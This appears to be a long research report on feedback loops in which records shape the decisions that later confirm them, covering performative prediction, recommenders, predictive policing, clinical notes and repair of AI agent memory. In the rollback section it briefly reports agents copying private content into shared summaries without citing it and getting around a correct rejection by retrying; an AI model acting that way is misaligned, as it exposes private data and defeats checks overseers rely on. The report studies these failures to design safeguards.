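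Many business decisions have only two outcomes, such as whether a customer gets credit or whether an order needs approval. Suppose customers with a recorded risk above 50% get harsh terms, which raise their default rate from 20% to 60%. The table compares what happens to a false record under this cutoff and under terms that vary smoothly with recorded risk.

| Round | Smooth terms, false record | Cutoff, false record | Cutoff, correct record |
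|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.370 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Eventually | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.200 |

With the cutoff, the false record drops to 0.6 and stays there. A record of 0.6 triggers harsh terms, harsh terms produce a 60% default rate, and the agent correctly records 60%. A record of 0.2 is just as stable, so where the company ends up depends on the starting record. Any false record above 0.5 leads to 40 extra defaults per 100 customers every round.

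This record would pass an accuracy check, because it predicts a 60% default rate and 60% of customers do default. In the experiments with planted errors, correct evidence elsewhere in the memory limited the damage, but here each new batch of evidence supports the error. Only outcomes under ordinary terms could expose it, either from old ledger entries or from similar customers who never got the harsh terms. If the agent had written "60% default on harsh terms," the record would be true and fairly harmless, but summaries tend to drop such conditions.

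Perdomo proves a more extreme version of this result. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a number slightly above it will match the outcomes as closely as desired on every bounded test that depends continuously on the forecast. Yet the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this setting. A forecast of zero would have given the event a 1% chance and reduced the error to 0.01.

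The false record persists only if the harsh terms keep the default rate above the cutoff that triggers them. If those terms raised the rate only to 40%, the record would fall to 0.4, the company would restore ordinary terms, and the next record would be a correct 0.2. Chance can also break the loop when each round has few customers. With 20 customers per round, half or fewer will default in about a quarter of rounds, which is enough to restore ordinary terms. With 100, this happens in about 3% of rounds.

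A cutoff can also leave a company with no stable record. Suppose 60% of customers would default without a reminder call and 20% would default with one, and the company calls only those whose recorded risk is above 50%. A record of 60% triggers calls, so the next record is 20%. The calls then stop, and the record returns to 60%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. An accuracy check would fail this record in every round, even though the calls reduce defaults, but would pass the harsh terms, which only do harm.

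### Stability without weak influence

Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level, and schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set threshold. Such cutoffs are common enough that Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice."

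When decisions strongly influence outcomes, a stable point can be hard to find even if the influence is smooth. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ rises slightly above 1, finding a stable point to high precision is PPAD-complete. This is as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, which has no known efficient method. The result holds even with squared loss and outcomes that respond linearly. The difficulty arises in the worst case with many parameters, not with a single number such as a default rate.

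Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both problems by letting the company choose at random among several models. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a company runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the outcomes the mixture brought about. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond, so cutoffs are allowed. The method in the deployment paper needs far fewer trials, roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ parameters, where $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted error. This is useful because putting a new model into use is often more expensive than collecting data.

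In the reminder-call example, the company could record the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest ones. The record would then stay around 0.5, and agents would make the calls in about a quarter of the rounds. This mix is stable, but the default rate would be 50%, while calling everyone in every round would lower it to 20%.

This kind of stability also doesn't help with the false record of 0.9 under harsh terms. Averaging all the outcomes from that start leads straight to 0.6. Farina and Perdomo see their result as an explanation of why common learning methods don't produce runaway loops, and it is a good one, but an entrenched error is also stable.

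### What the loop converges to

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, approaches strong influence by splitting the outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model, $s$, and a part proportional to the prediction, $b\theta$. In the customer example, $s=0.2$ and $b=0.4$. Adding a penalty $\delta$ for large predictions gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{s+b\,\theta_t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges if $|b|<1+\delta$. A large enough penalty can therefore control any linear influence, however strong. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that heavy penalties can also remove the meaningful solutions. Hardt's answer is that the ranking survives even though the absolute numbers don't.

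Suppose two groups of customers have underlying risks $s$ of 10% and 20%, and $b$, the strength of the agents' reaction, is 0.4 for both. Without a penalty, their recorded risks settle at $s/(1-b)$, or 17% and 33%. Both are too high, but their order is right, which is enough for a company that only wants to know whom to call first. If agents react more strongly to the safer group, that group can look riskier. With $b=0.7$ for the safer group and 0.2 for the other, the recorded risks settle at 33% and 25%.

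Hardt also shows how to measure the influence from three records in a row. In the smooth example these were 0.900, 0.560 and 0.424, so

$$b=\frac{0.424-0.560}{0.560-0.900}=0.4, \qquad s=0.560-0.4\times0.900=0.2.$$

A company that kept old versions of its records could thus recover the underlying 20% without an experiment. But the method assumes a linear response that doesn't change over time, so it fails under the cutoff, where correction is most needed. The three records there are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which give $b=0$ and $s=0.6$. From these values, the company would wrongly conclude that it has no influence and that its customers really are that risky.

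Another of his results concerns language models retrained on a growing pool of real and machine-written text. The same algebra applies to any record that is an average of everything in a store. If each round adds $r$ fresh, independent observations and $g$ copies of the current average, the error after $t$ rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$t^{-r/(r+g)}.$$

Halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds when there are nine copies for every fresh observation, and the average never changes when there are only copies. Fresh observations help only if the record hasn't influenced them, which isn't true of a default under harsh terms.

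### When customers carry the past with them

So far, the default rate has depended only on the current terms. In reality, a customer who paid high interest last quarter has less cash this quarter. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the current model. If $\varepsilon$ limits the sensitivity to both, retraining converges when

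$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)<1.$$

Under squared loss, this lowers the largest influence at which retraining still converges from 1 to 1/2. The past now affects each round twice, through the customers' condition and through the record that agents derive from it. If each has a weight of 0.4, every round multiplies the error by 0.8 instead of 0.4. After three rounds, 51% of the original error remains, compared with 6% when only the current terms matter. If each weight is 0.6, the error grows by a fifth per round until something else stops it, although retraining would have converged without the effect of the past.

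Brown and colleagues also studied the effect of waiting before retraining. In a simulation with credit data, three groups of loan applicants learned of each new scoring rule at different times. A lender that retrained only after all three groups had caught up needed fewer updates in some settings, but one that retrained every round always converged sooner in calendar time. Agents that rewrite a customer's file after every task don't wait, so they may record a reaction that is still under way.

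The distance between stable and optimal points can also be larger in this setting, by a factor of up to $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. Brown and colleagues caution that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed response exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They advise reading their guarantees as conditional on the world's reaction being mild enough.

### How well the theory fits agents

The convergence theorem applies directly to a narrow kind of agent memory. The program must keep a numerical score and refit it to fresh outcomes by minimizing squared error, and the agents' decisions must vary smoothly with the score. Perdomo and colleagues analyzed this kind of loop, and a company could run a credit score or a ranking of sales leads this way. But these papers study predictive models, and none tests agents that read and write notes.

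Written memory has no obvious counterpart to $\varepsilon$, because a tiny edit to a text can have a huge effect. "Needs approval" and "needs no approval" differ by one short word but lead to opposite actions. Agents also often choose between a few fixed responses, such as approving an order, refusing it or asking a person, so their behavior can jump even if the memory changes gradually.

The update is a bigger problem, because a model that rewrites a customer's file isn't minimizing any stated loss and may not do what a minimizer would. When GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote lessons drawn from correct puzzle solutions, the lessons got worse even though nothing outside had changed. A written record can therefore drift even if the company influences its customers weakly and smoothly, which is the case where the theory predicts that errors fade.

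Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome that would correct a record. The wholesaler's customer has to pay in advance, so the agents can't learn whether it would otherwise pay late. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same gap in lending, where future data may cover only approved loans. The note about the customer would then stay unchanged, without fading toward 1/3 or becoming true, and an agent might even count the lack of late payments as proof that the policy works.

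The 2026 results on mixtures remove half of the difficulty. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to outcomes that depend on the whole history of models, again without any assumption about the response, so it holds even when customers' responses change abruptly or depend on models from long ago. The theorem still requires numerical parameters and an algorithm with a no-regret guarantee. A program that weighs several numerical forecasts can have such a guarantee, but nobody has shown that a language model updating its notes does.

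The self-confirming record carries over best because it needs little theory. It requires only a policy with a cutoff, a treatment that keeps outcomes beyond that cutoff, and an agent that honestly records what it sees. The agent doesn't have to minimize a loss, and the record can be a sentence or a number. The distinction between stable and optimal also carries over, since it depends on comparing outcomes and not on how the agent arrived at its record. A store may have stopped changing because decisions based on it keep producing evidence that confirms it.

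The more comforting conclusions apply to agents with written memory only by analogy. These include the conclusions that errors fade when influence is weak, that stable points lie within a limited distance of optimal ones, and that rankings survive. The conclusion about errors would be fairly easy to test with simulated customers. Researchers could give identical agents memories that differ in one false entry, let the agents' decisions affect how the customers behave, and check whether the terms recommended in the memories end up the same.

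## What earlier loops did in recommendation, policing and medical records

Video sites, police departments and hospitals had feedback loops between decisions and records long before AI agents existed. Researchers have simulated these loops and, in a few cases, measured them in the field.

### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or products to show someone, logs what the person clicks, and learns from that log what to show next. The log contains no data on items the system never showed. If the system underestimates someone's interest in jazz, it shows little jazz, collects few clicks on jazz, and so gets little data that could correct its estimate.

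Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user picked one, guided by their own taste and by the item's rank in a list. They compared four common types of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that knew every user's tastes, and measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped.

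When a recommender trained only once, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. When it retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing without making users better off. This happened with all four common types of recommender. Users who benefited less from the system generally had choices that overlapped more with their nearest neighbor's. Users' tastes had not changed, so the log made them look more alike than they were.

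Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change too. In their simulation, a single user has an interest $\mu$ in each item, which is positive for things the user likes. A click raises the interest by a small step $\delta$, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. The average change is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t]=\delta\,\big(2\phi(\mu_t)-1\big), \qquad \phi(\mu)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}},$$

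where $\phi(\mu)$ is the chance of a click. At $\mu=1$ the user clicks 73% of the time, so the interest grows by $0.46\delta$ on average. At $\mu=-1$ it shrinks by as much. Jiang and colleagues prove that under broad conditions of this kind, interest in an item eventually grows without limit in one direction or the other, provided the system keeps showing the item.

A recommender that knows the user's interests exactly drives them to an extreme faster than one that is still learning them, because it keeps showing what the user already likes. Showing items at random only slows the process, but a steady supply of new items can prevent it by limiting how often any one item appears. This result depends mostly on the assumption that clicks strengthen interest, but people also get bored.

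### What happened with real users

A field experiment shows that the loop exists and can defeat the purpose of the people running the system. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Compared with a randomly chosen control group, users who got the boosted videos used the platform 14.75% more late at night during the campaign week, and 2.18% more overall. The increase lasted weeks after the boost ended.

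According to Luo and colleagues, the system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. The campaign produced clicks that revealed this, and the system kept recommending similar content. Habit might also explain part of the lasting increase. If Luo and colleagues are right, the loop corrected a mistaken record of what users liked, but behavior still moved away from what the campaign's organizers intended.

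Effects on opinion have been much harder to find. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. Some always saw two recommendations from each side, while others saw three from the side of the video they had just watched and one from the opposing side.

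The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos in liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it in conservatives' choices by 12 points. Opinions hardly changed. Only one of these three experiments found significant shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An audit of YouTube itself also suggests that the algorithm is not the main cause of extreme viewing. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used automated accounts that watched the same videos as real users, so that YouTube's recommendations would adapt to them. It then compared what the real users went on to watch with what an account would see if it only followed recommendations. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes one of the researchers, Manoel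 Ribeiro, as concluding that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do.

### Why simulations and field results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the loop. The simulations measured choices, and recommendations changed choices in the YouTube-style experiments too. Those experiments also tested whether watching different videos changes people's opinions. Chaney and colleagues had assumed that this kind of effect does not occur, while Jiang and colleagues had assumed that it does.

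The experiments also ran the loop only briefly. Participants spent about 23 minutes on the site and chose from recommendations the researchers had collected beforehand, so no system retrained on their clicks. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure. Two of them had also worked on the 2017 simulation, in which the damage came only from repeated retraining. Simulations have limits too, since simulated users can't leave the site or arrive at a video from somewhere else.

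Comparing groups at one moment can also hide a trend. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using data from Amazon and Last.fm. At any fixed rate of following recommendations, each user's consumption became less varied over time. But at the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often had more varied consumption than those who followed them less, which makes recommenders appear to increase variety.

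The recommender may not be the main cause of that decline, because how often simulated users followed it affected the starting level much more than the trend. When they chose for themselves, 80% of their options were popular items or ones they had chosen before, which could narrow their consumption even without the recommender. To settle this, a field study would need to follow a group with no recommender for months.

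### Predictive policing

Police departments use software to predict where crime will occur and send patrols there. Officers discover crimes only where they patrol, and those crimes go into the data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of colored balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every morning the department draws a ball, sends its one patrol to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that color.

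Suppose crime is equally common in both districts and, to keep the numbers simple, every patrol discovers one crime. One possible run looks like this:

| Day | Records, A : B | Chance of patrolling A | Patrol goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% | A |
| 4 | 4 : 1 | 80% | B |
| 5 | 4 : 2 | 67% | A |
| 6 | 5 : 2 | 71% | |

The first patrol went to A by chance, and that made the second more likely to go there. If each district starts with one record, this procedure sends the first three patrols to the same district half the time, whereas a fair coin would do so a quarter of the time. Each district's share of patrols eventually settles, but every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

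With more records at the start, the final share of patrols stays close to the initial one. In the Oakland data that Ensign and colleagues used, the two districts with the most incidents had 609 and 379. If crime were equally common in both, the model would still send about 62% of patrols to the first district indefinitely. The old imbalance would persist because patrols would keep finding crimes in the proportions the records predict.

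Unequal crime rates produce the runaway loop of the paper's title. If patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. This can be very slow. If each district starts with 100 records, the second has two thirds of the records, on the average path, only after the total passes 300,000. With the larger gap that the researchers estimated for the two Oakland districts, the district with 56.7% of the crime was getting nearly all patrols within 1,000 simulated days. That simulation also deleted about 1% of records per day, which speeds up the process by giving new records more weight.

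Including crimes that residents report partly corrects the problem, because residents call from both districts regardless of where police patrol. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the model's formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 57%. This result depends on residents reporting crimes at the true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that they don't.

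The researchers also propose correcting the records by keeping each crime a patrol discovers with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other district. Suppose the department sends 900 of 1,000 patrols to A and 100 to B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district. On average, the patrols find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps 10% of the crimes from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine in each, so the records correctly show equal crime.

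If the chance in B were 11%, the corrected counts would average 9 and 9.9, again in the right proportion. This method leaves more than 80% of the discoveries unused. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol's chance of being there corrects the same bias without discarding anything. Both methods require the department to know that chance, and neither can recover anything about a district that patrols never visit. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial system, filtering the inputs by the first method brought predictions near the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. This evidence all comes from models and simulations, so it doesn't establish how much the bias has skewed real patrols.

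### Notes that doctors copied

People entrenched errors in medical records well before AI drafted any of them. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all 104 million notes that staff at the Penn Medicine hospitals and clinics wrote about adult patients between 2015 and 2020. Words counted as duplicated if they belonged to a run of ten that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Overall, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Almost half of the duplicated text came from a note by someone else.

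Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copying creates "viral copies of errata" that can spread until nobody can correct them all. They didn't count errors, so their study shows how much opportunity errors had to spread but not how often they did. Their count of duplicated text includes text from shared templates but misses paraphrases.

Medical records software requires a new note for each visit, and few people have time to read the old ones. Copying is therefore the main way to keep important facts in view, and not necessarily a sign of carelessness. A ban on copying would leave those facts scattered across hundreds of documents. Company agents solve the same problem in the same way when they restate old records in every new summary.

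### Notes that AI drafts

AI tools now listen to appointments and draft the notes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* mentions a rollout that covered more than 300,000 visits in ten weeks. In its authors' cardiology clinic, one such tool wrote the Dutch word for plant care instead of pantoprazole, a stomach drug, which any reader would catch. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described an earlier cancer, and that could easily pass for a real instruction.

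Even a low error rate per sentence can leave serious errors in many AI-written notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences, in which 1.47% contained invented content and 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If errors occurred independently, about 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one that serious. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that the notes people already write in intensive care are also prone to errors, especially omissions.

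In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how AI-written notes affect the next AI that reads them. They took records of 300 hospital admissions from before AI drafting, inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes, and had other models summarize the whole stay. The final summaries got slightly worse with all seven models. When AI text made up half the record, a model rating accuracy from 1 to 5 gave scores 0.47 points lower than with the same amount of copied human text. AI rewordings of human notes did no harm, so the loss came from the content of the inserted summaries, not their style.

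The researchers also added a single unsupported diagnosis to a note, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's actual condition, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. Standard quality scores didn't reveal the difference. The model almost always kept the hedge, whereas hedges disappeared quickly in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of rewritten news articles. A doctor reviewed 24 of the additions and considered 14 truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and the doctor thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The experiment covered only one pass through the loop.

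### Hospital models that learn from their own effects

Hospitals also use models that predict which patients will die or get worse. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated what happens when such a model is retrained on patients whose care it has influenced. They used intensive-care data in which about 10% of patients died, and assumed the worst case, in which every wrong prediction of death that a doctor believes comes true. If the model wrongly flags 20% of the patients who would have survived, recorded deaths rise from 10% to 28% of all patients. A model retrained on those records then wrongly flags even more patients.

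When doctors fully trusted the model, false alarms kept rising. A model that was never retrained did better than one that was, although retraining was clearly better when predictions had no influence. In one test, AUC, a common accuracy measure, stayed flat while false alarms rose, because it measures only whether a model ranks patients in the right order, and that order had barely changed.

Doctors who sometimes overruled the model slowed the loop considerably. Leaving every patient the model had flagged out of the new training data worked almost as well as leaving out only the mislabeled ones, which no hospital could identify.

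Measurements from a real hospital suggest a milder problem that runs in the opposite direction. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. If an alert leads to treatment that saves a patient, the data show a high-risk patient who recovered, and retraining on that data lowers the model's risk estimates for similar patients. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often this happens, then simulated retraining. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Using one model to adjust care can also affect the later performance of other models, according to research described in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

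### How company agents compare

The older loops differ from those of company agents in how fast they run, how much they produce, who checks the record, and whether anyone observes outcomes independently.

| Loop | Time per round | Volume | Who checks the record | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | From one retraining to the next | Over 2 billion monthly users on YouTube | Rarely anyone | Little, since clicks depend on what the system shows |
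| Policing | About a day | Hundreds of past incidents per busy district | Varies by department | Crimes that residents report |
| Clinical notes | About a day for hospital patients | About 48,000 notes a day at Penn Medicine | The clinician who signs | Examinations, test results and the patient |
| Hospital risk models | From one retraining to the next | Every patient the model scores | Staff who treat the patient | Little for patients whose care the model changed |
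| Company agents | Often minutes | Can exceed what staff can read | Often only the next agent | Depends on the task |

Clinical notes are the closest match to agents' notes, because many authors write text that others rely on later. A hospital patient's file gets ten daily notes over ten days, and someone sees the patient each day. Agents that save a note after every task could add ten in an afternoon, before any manager opens the file.

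Hospitals already had more notes than people could check. Steinkamp and colleagues estimate that a doctor with ten patients a day would have to review at least 85 pages of notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited their own AI-drafted notes and considered the tool safe only if someone examined each note before submitting it. Those clinicians could compare a note with the visit they had attended, but an agent reading a customer's file usually has only other files to compare it with.

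Independent evidence seems to matter more than speed. In the Oakland example, giving half the weight to residents' reports reduced the long-run error from 43 percentage points to about 3. Some company records can also be checked against independent evidence, though notes about a customer's character cannot. A customer's payments reach the wholesaler's bank account whatever an agent has written about that customer, and a software test can fail even if an agent has confidently written that the code works.

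The most reassuring field results are also the hardest to apply to AI agents. In the YouTube-style experiments, 23 minutes of slanted videos barely changed opinions that people had formed over years. An agent that starts each task with a fresh context has no long-held opinion of a customer to weigh against the customer's file.

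## Ways to check and correct the loop, and what the law requires

An agent that has only a customer's file can't tell if the file is wrong, so a company has to build checks around the agent. The table sorts the main remedies by where they act, with figures from the experiments in earlier sections.

| Stage | Remedy | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Save only results that match a known answer | Botched work | Facts that change later | Someone has to know the answer |
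| Writing | Label who made each claim and who agreed to it | Suggestions recorded as decisions | Wrong labels | Very little |
| Keeping | Rebuild summaries from the full history | Errors added by rewriting | Errors in the history itself | 1.2 to 3 times the reading |
| Keeping | Trace a bad source and withdraw what came from it | Copies and conclusions | Links nobody recorded | Some good records |
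| Retrieving | Filter out revoked records | Anything marked as revoked | Changes nobody marked | Very little |
| Acting | Compare each action with the original request | Forbidden actions | False facts | 1.6 points of completed work |
| Acting | Read back the result | Actions that silently failed | Harm that shows up later | Over twice the model calls |

Checking a record when it is written protects every later task, but at that point no one knows how agents will use it. By the time an agent acts, the stakes are clear, but any error in the record may already have spread.

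Most of the later checks depend on knowing where a record came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes labeling every memory entry with its time and type of source (a principal's statement, a retrieved document or a model's inference). It would also keep inferences out of long-term memory. That rule would have stopped the wholesaler's first note, because "possible credit risk" was an inference from one unpaid invoice. But it would also exclude most of the lessons that make agent memory useful.

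Tzitzikas and colleagues propose a softer rule, in which an agent looks up the evidence whenever its confidence in a memory falls below a threshold. The rule works only if the agent's confidence is low when the memory is wrong, and an agent has little reason to doubt a memory that reads "recurring credit concerns".

### Tracing a bad record

To undo an error, a system has to know each record's lineage, the chain of sources behind it. For every record it needs an identifier, the time, the author and the identifiers of the sources. It also has to log which records each action relied on. If $F$ is the set of faulty records and $\mathrm{Anc}(v)$ the set of all direct and indirect sources of record $v$, the records to examine are

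$$\mathrm{Cl}(F)=F\cup\{v:\mathrm{Anc}(v)\cap F\neq\emptyset\}.$$

Suppose the wholesaler's file holds five records.

| Record | Text | What the agent had in its context | What the agent named as its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payer, possible credit risk | List of overdue invoices | List of overdue invoices |
| 2 | Some credit concerns | Record 1 | Record 1 |
| 3 | Recurring credit concerns | Records 1 and 2 | Records 1 and 2 |
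| 4 | Confirm the address before shipping | Record 2 and a courier's return notice | Courier's return notice |
| 5 | Prepayment required | Record 3 | "Account history" |

The manager finds the bounced email and withdraws record 1. The third column links record 1 to records 2 and 3, record 2 to record 4, and record 3 to record 5, so the system removes all five from search. Record 4 can return at once because the courier's notice supports it. Agents then rewrite records 2 and 3 from the invoices and the bounced email, and decide the payment terms again.

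The last column leads only to records 2 and 3. "Account history" identifies no record, so the prepayment demand stays in force.

### Systems that roll back errors

Ding and colleagues found rollback in none of the works they surveyed from before 2025 and in 9.5% of those from 2026.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows from databases the idea of keeping a new record as a draft until it is approved. Before other agents can rely on the record, the software checks the writer's confidence or the source's authority, whether the record is still valid, whether it conflicts with another record, and whether anyone is withdrawing one of its sources. While a draft is pending, the software blocks irreversible actions such as refunds.

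When someone withdraws a record, MemTX follows the links to everything derived from it. It revokes conclusions and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. For each action, it logs a step that would compensate for it or a note that nothing can.

In 56 scenarios that combined several faults, agents running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 92.9% with MemTX and 76.8% with the best alternative. In 90 simpler scenarios the two were about equal, at 75.6% with MemTX and 77.8% with the alternative. In a separate test of 24 refund cases, that alternative led to wrong refunds in a quarter of cases and MemTX in none. The researchers wrote the scenarios around the faults that MemTX addresses, so these margins are probably larger than a company would see.

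In one group of cases from the same tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary without naming the original, then acted on the summary. All nine memory systems failed every one of these cases with all five models. MemTX can block such a copy if the agent declares its source, but otherwise it has no link to check. Agents also got around a correct rejection by retrying, because an outdated record no longer counted as late in a new transaction.

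### The price of complete lineage

An agent asked to name its sources may list only what it would cite and leave out other things that shaped what it wrote. Linera, software that Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) describe in *Forget the Lineage*, therefore counts everything in the model's context as a source instead of asking the agent. They built it to handle requests to erase personal data. Each memory's encryption key depends on the keys of all its sources, so destroying one source's key makes every memory derived from that source unreadable, including copies in backups.

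Researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and then asked the system to forget them. When each record had an independent key, an attacker holding all the files and current keys could still recover 67 of the secrets, because the model had copied them into its notes. When the software guessed the three most likely sources of each note, the attacker could learn what 13 of the secrets were about. When the software logged everything, the attacker learned nothing about the secrets.

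Complete logging also condemns many good records. If a company withdraws a random share $p$ of its source messages, a record written from $f$ messages is lost with probability

$$1-(1-p)^f.$$

With $p=1\%$, this is 3.9% for a record based on four messages and 84% for one based on 180. In the experiment, where $f$ varied, withdrawing 1% of messages removed 3.8% of memories when the model had written them from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it had read whole sessions and earlier summaries. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored answer quality. Later corrections therefore take much less work if agents write from a few sources at a time.

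Only about a quarter of the descendants of a wrong fact needed repair in simulations by Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026, *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*). Suppose the wholesaler demands prepayment from any customer that is either new or a credit risk, and one customer is recorded as both. Withdrawing the note about credit risk doesn't change the demand for prepayment, because the customer is still new.

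Chae and colleagues asked a model to link each conclusion to the records that materially supported it. Following these links found only about half of all descendants in the longest chains, but at least 95% of the wrong descendants in chains of every length. Following random links, matched for number and accuracy, found about two thirds of the wrong descendants.

This result may differ from the failures in the MemTX tests because the tasks were different. Chae and colleagues gave a model the conclusion, the rule behind it and a list of candidate records, then asked it to choose from the list. The MemTX agents had to declare their sources while doing another task. Asking for sources separately might therefore work much better than relying on agents to declare them during other work, at least where explicit rules connect the facts.

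Losing links by accident does far more harm than leaving out links that don't matter. A single missing link can hide everything derived through it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 1% of links were deleted at random, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in use after a repair. When 5% were deleted, 61.8% stayed in use. Six existing memory systems, which don't trace descendants, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected records in use.

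Their own method withdraws all descendants before repairing any of them, so that agents don't keep reading the faulty versions during the repair. But after the repair, only 5% to 45% of the records that the system considered repairable came back into use, depending on the data and the type of change. A company that corrects errors this way will lose a good deal of memory.

### Repair after a failure

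*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a task that has already gone wrong and a list of the faulty memories behind it. The system follows the links from those memories, keeps any step that also has an independent trusted source, and reruns only the steps the corrected answer needs. In 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support, it produced a correct answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% for a model asked to judge what to repair. It kept every good memory and used 41.8% fewer model calls.

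However, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases when agents used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the model judge. This may be partly because one trusted source is enough to save a step, even if the source supports only half of the step. If record 4 said "confirm the address and ask for a deposit," the courier's notice would save both instructions.

The system also sets aside an unsupported memory only if that memory still contains a telltale detail from the faulty one, such as a number, a date or a status. "Some credit concerns" contains no number or date, so the system might well keep it. Summaries that have become vague are therefore both less informative and harder to clean up. Someone must first identify the faulty memory for the method to work.

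### Measuring the loop

A company can use a random holdout to measure how much the loop helps or harms overall, which it can't learn from repairing known errors. It picks perhaps 5% of its customers at random, and the agents serving them read invoices, contracts and emails but no agent-written notes. The difference in error rates between these customers and the rest is the effect of the notes. The company picks customers instead of single tasks because one decision about a customer can affect the next.

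The outcomes have to come from outside the loop, such as bank payments or an auditor's reading of the original documents.

By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference $\delta$ from a much larger group takes about

$$\frac{8\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

holdout cases, where $p$ is the usual error rate. To distinguish 13% from 10%, the wholesaler would need about 800. If it handles 1,000 cases a week and holds out 5%, that takes 16 weeks, or longer if the same few customers keep returning. A holdout can therefore measure a steady effect but won't warn of a sudden one.

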